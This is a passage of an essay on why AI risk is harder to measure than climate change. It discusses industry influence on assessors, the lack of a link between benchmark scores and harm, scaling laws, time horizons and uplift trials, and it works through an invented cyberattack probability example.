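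Competition helps a little. Rival developers know enough to dispute one another's claims, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan did with OpenAI's proposal on perplexity, and outside testers can contradict a company about any model on sale. But every developer benefits if the public believes the industry as a whole is safe, so rivals have little reason to challenge one another on that point.

This was one reason participants in the 2026 workshop had doubts about copying the IPCC. They liked how it combines results from many independently developed models, but expected AI companies to press any similar body to play down the risks. They also thought the IPCC had understated how fast the climate was changing.

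The evidence for that last criticism is mixed. The worry about pressure from industry is more serious, and *Open Problems* offers no complete solution. A large, representative body would have more legitimacy but would give interested parties more chances to influence it. A small expert body might work better but might also fail to win people's trust or get the information it needs. Participants agreed that an organisation which provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

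Companies have commercial stakes in both AI and climate. The important difference is that AI companies control access to what others need to measure, while oil companies never had that control over what climate scientists measured.

### From a measurement to harm

Carbon dioxide has a unit, and physicists can calculate what more of it does. Supran and colleagues used a standard approximation for the extra heat that the gas traps, in watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface:

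extra heat = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts. For the rise at Mauna Loa between 1959 and 2025, the formula gives:

5.35 × ln(427 ÷ 316) = about 1.6 watts

Climate models convert the extra heat into degrees of warming, and a carbon budget converts a temperature limit into an amount of carbon dioxide. Scientists can estimate the extra heat with more certainty than the warming it will cause, and the warming with more certainty than the number of failed harvests or deaths that will follow. Governments also disagree about how much harm to accept. But researchers can test each step separately, and they already know that more carbon dioxide means more warming.

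An AI test score has no comparable link to harm. *Open Problems* treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well others defend it.

Suppose that a cyberattack has three steps. In this invented example, an attacker has a 40% chance of writing a malicious program that works, a 50% chance of getting it into the target's network and a 5% chance of escaping detection. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is:

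0.40 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 1%

An AI model could then help in different ways.

| Improvement due to AI | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Writing the program: 40% to 80% | 2% |
| Escaping detection: 5% to 25% | 5% |
| Both | 10% |

A programming benchmark might detect the first improvement but miss the second, which matters more. AI models that are good at one step are also likely to be good at others, yet most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Accounting for these connections soon becomes laborious, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Defenders can also use AI, which might cancel out the whole gain.

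Climate modellers can check old projections against the warming that followed. Researchers who model catastrophic risks from AI cannot do this, because the catastrophes have not happened and the research aims to prevent them. The baseline is also disappearing, because once attackers use AI routinely, researchers will struggle to find out what those attackers could have done without it.

Developers make the problem worse when they train models to do well on popular tests, because scores can then rise faster than the abilities the tests are meant to measure. The series eventually ends when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement.

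This is the most serious of the four differences. Laws can open up private data, and assessors can publish more often, but a government still wouldn't know how much harm to expect from a model that scores 74% on an exam.

### Whether scaling laws or time horizons could help

AI researchers do have something that looks like a physical law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls steadily as training compute grows. If the developer chooses the size of the model well:

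new loss ÷ old loss = (new compute ÷ old compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Developers can use such a formula to predict the result of an expensive training run from cheaper ones.

A scaling law links an input to a measurement, much as carbon accounting links emissions to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The comparison fails at the next step, because the scaling law does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, let alone what people will do with them. Kaplan himself has pointed out that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability because of later training. The law's exponent also comes from experiments rather than a deeper theory, so it can change when developers change their data or methods.

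Time horizons are measured in hours, a unit that officials understand even if they have never heard of loss. The scale has no upper limit, although METR still has to find tasks long enough to use it. But the hours depend on how experienced the human worker is, and they don't measure danger, since a two-hour task in accounting counts the same as a two-hour task in virology.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines about 40 benchmarks, which makes it useful for spotting changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Because the two series use different units, it is hard to tell whether they show different changes in AI or the same change measured differently.

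A single score on the index is also less precise than it looks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of 15.3 points a year, shown in a chart in the United Nations report, that range equals more than five months of progress.

Trials with people come closer to measuring harm. Researchers can set two groups of novice hackers the same challenge, give only one group access to a model, and compare their success rates, which need no special scale. *Open Problems* proposes using such trials to check individual steps in a risk model, since nobody can yet check the whole. But each trial covers only one task and one kind of attacker, and researchers would have to repeat it as models improve.

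Governments can make some decisions without a common unit. Climate scientists and epidemiologists often combine forecasts from several models, and workshop participants wanted AI researchers to do the same. If two risk models gave very different figures for the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks but agreed that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, a government could still choose between the safeguards.

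Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is harder. Participants thought many current methods probably gave only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small share of the ways harm could happen. A regulator setting a safety limit needs a cautious upper estimate, and nobody yet has a reliable way to produce one.
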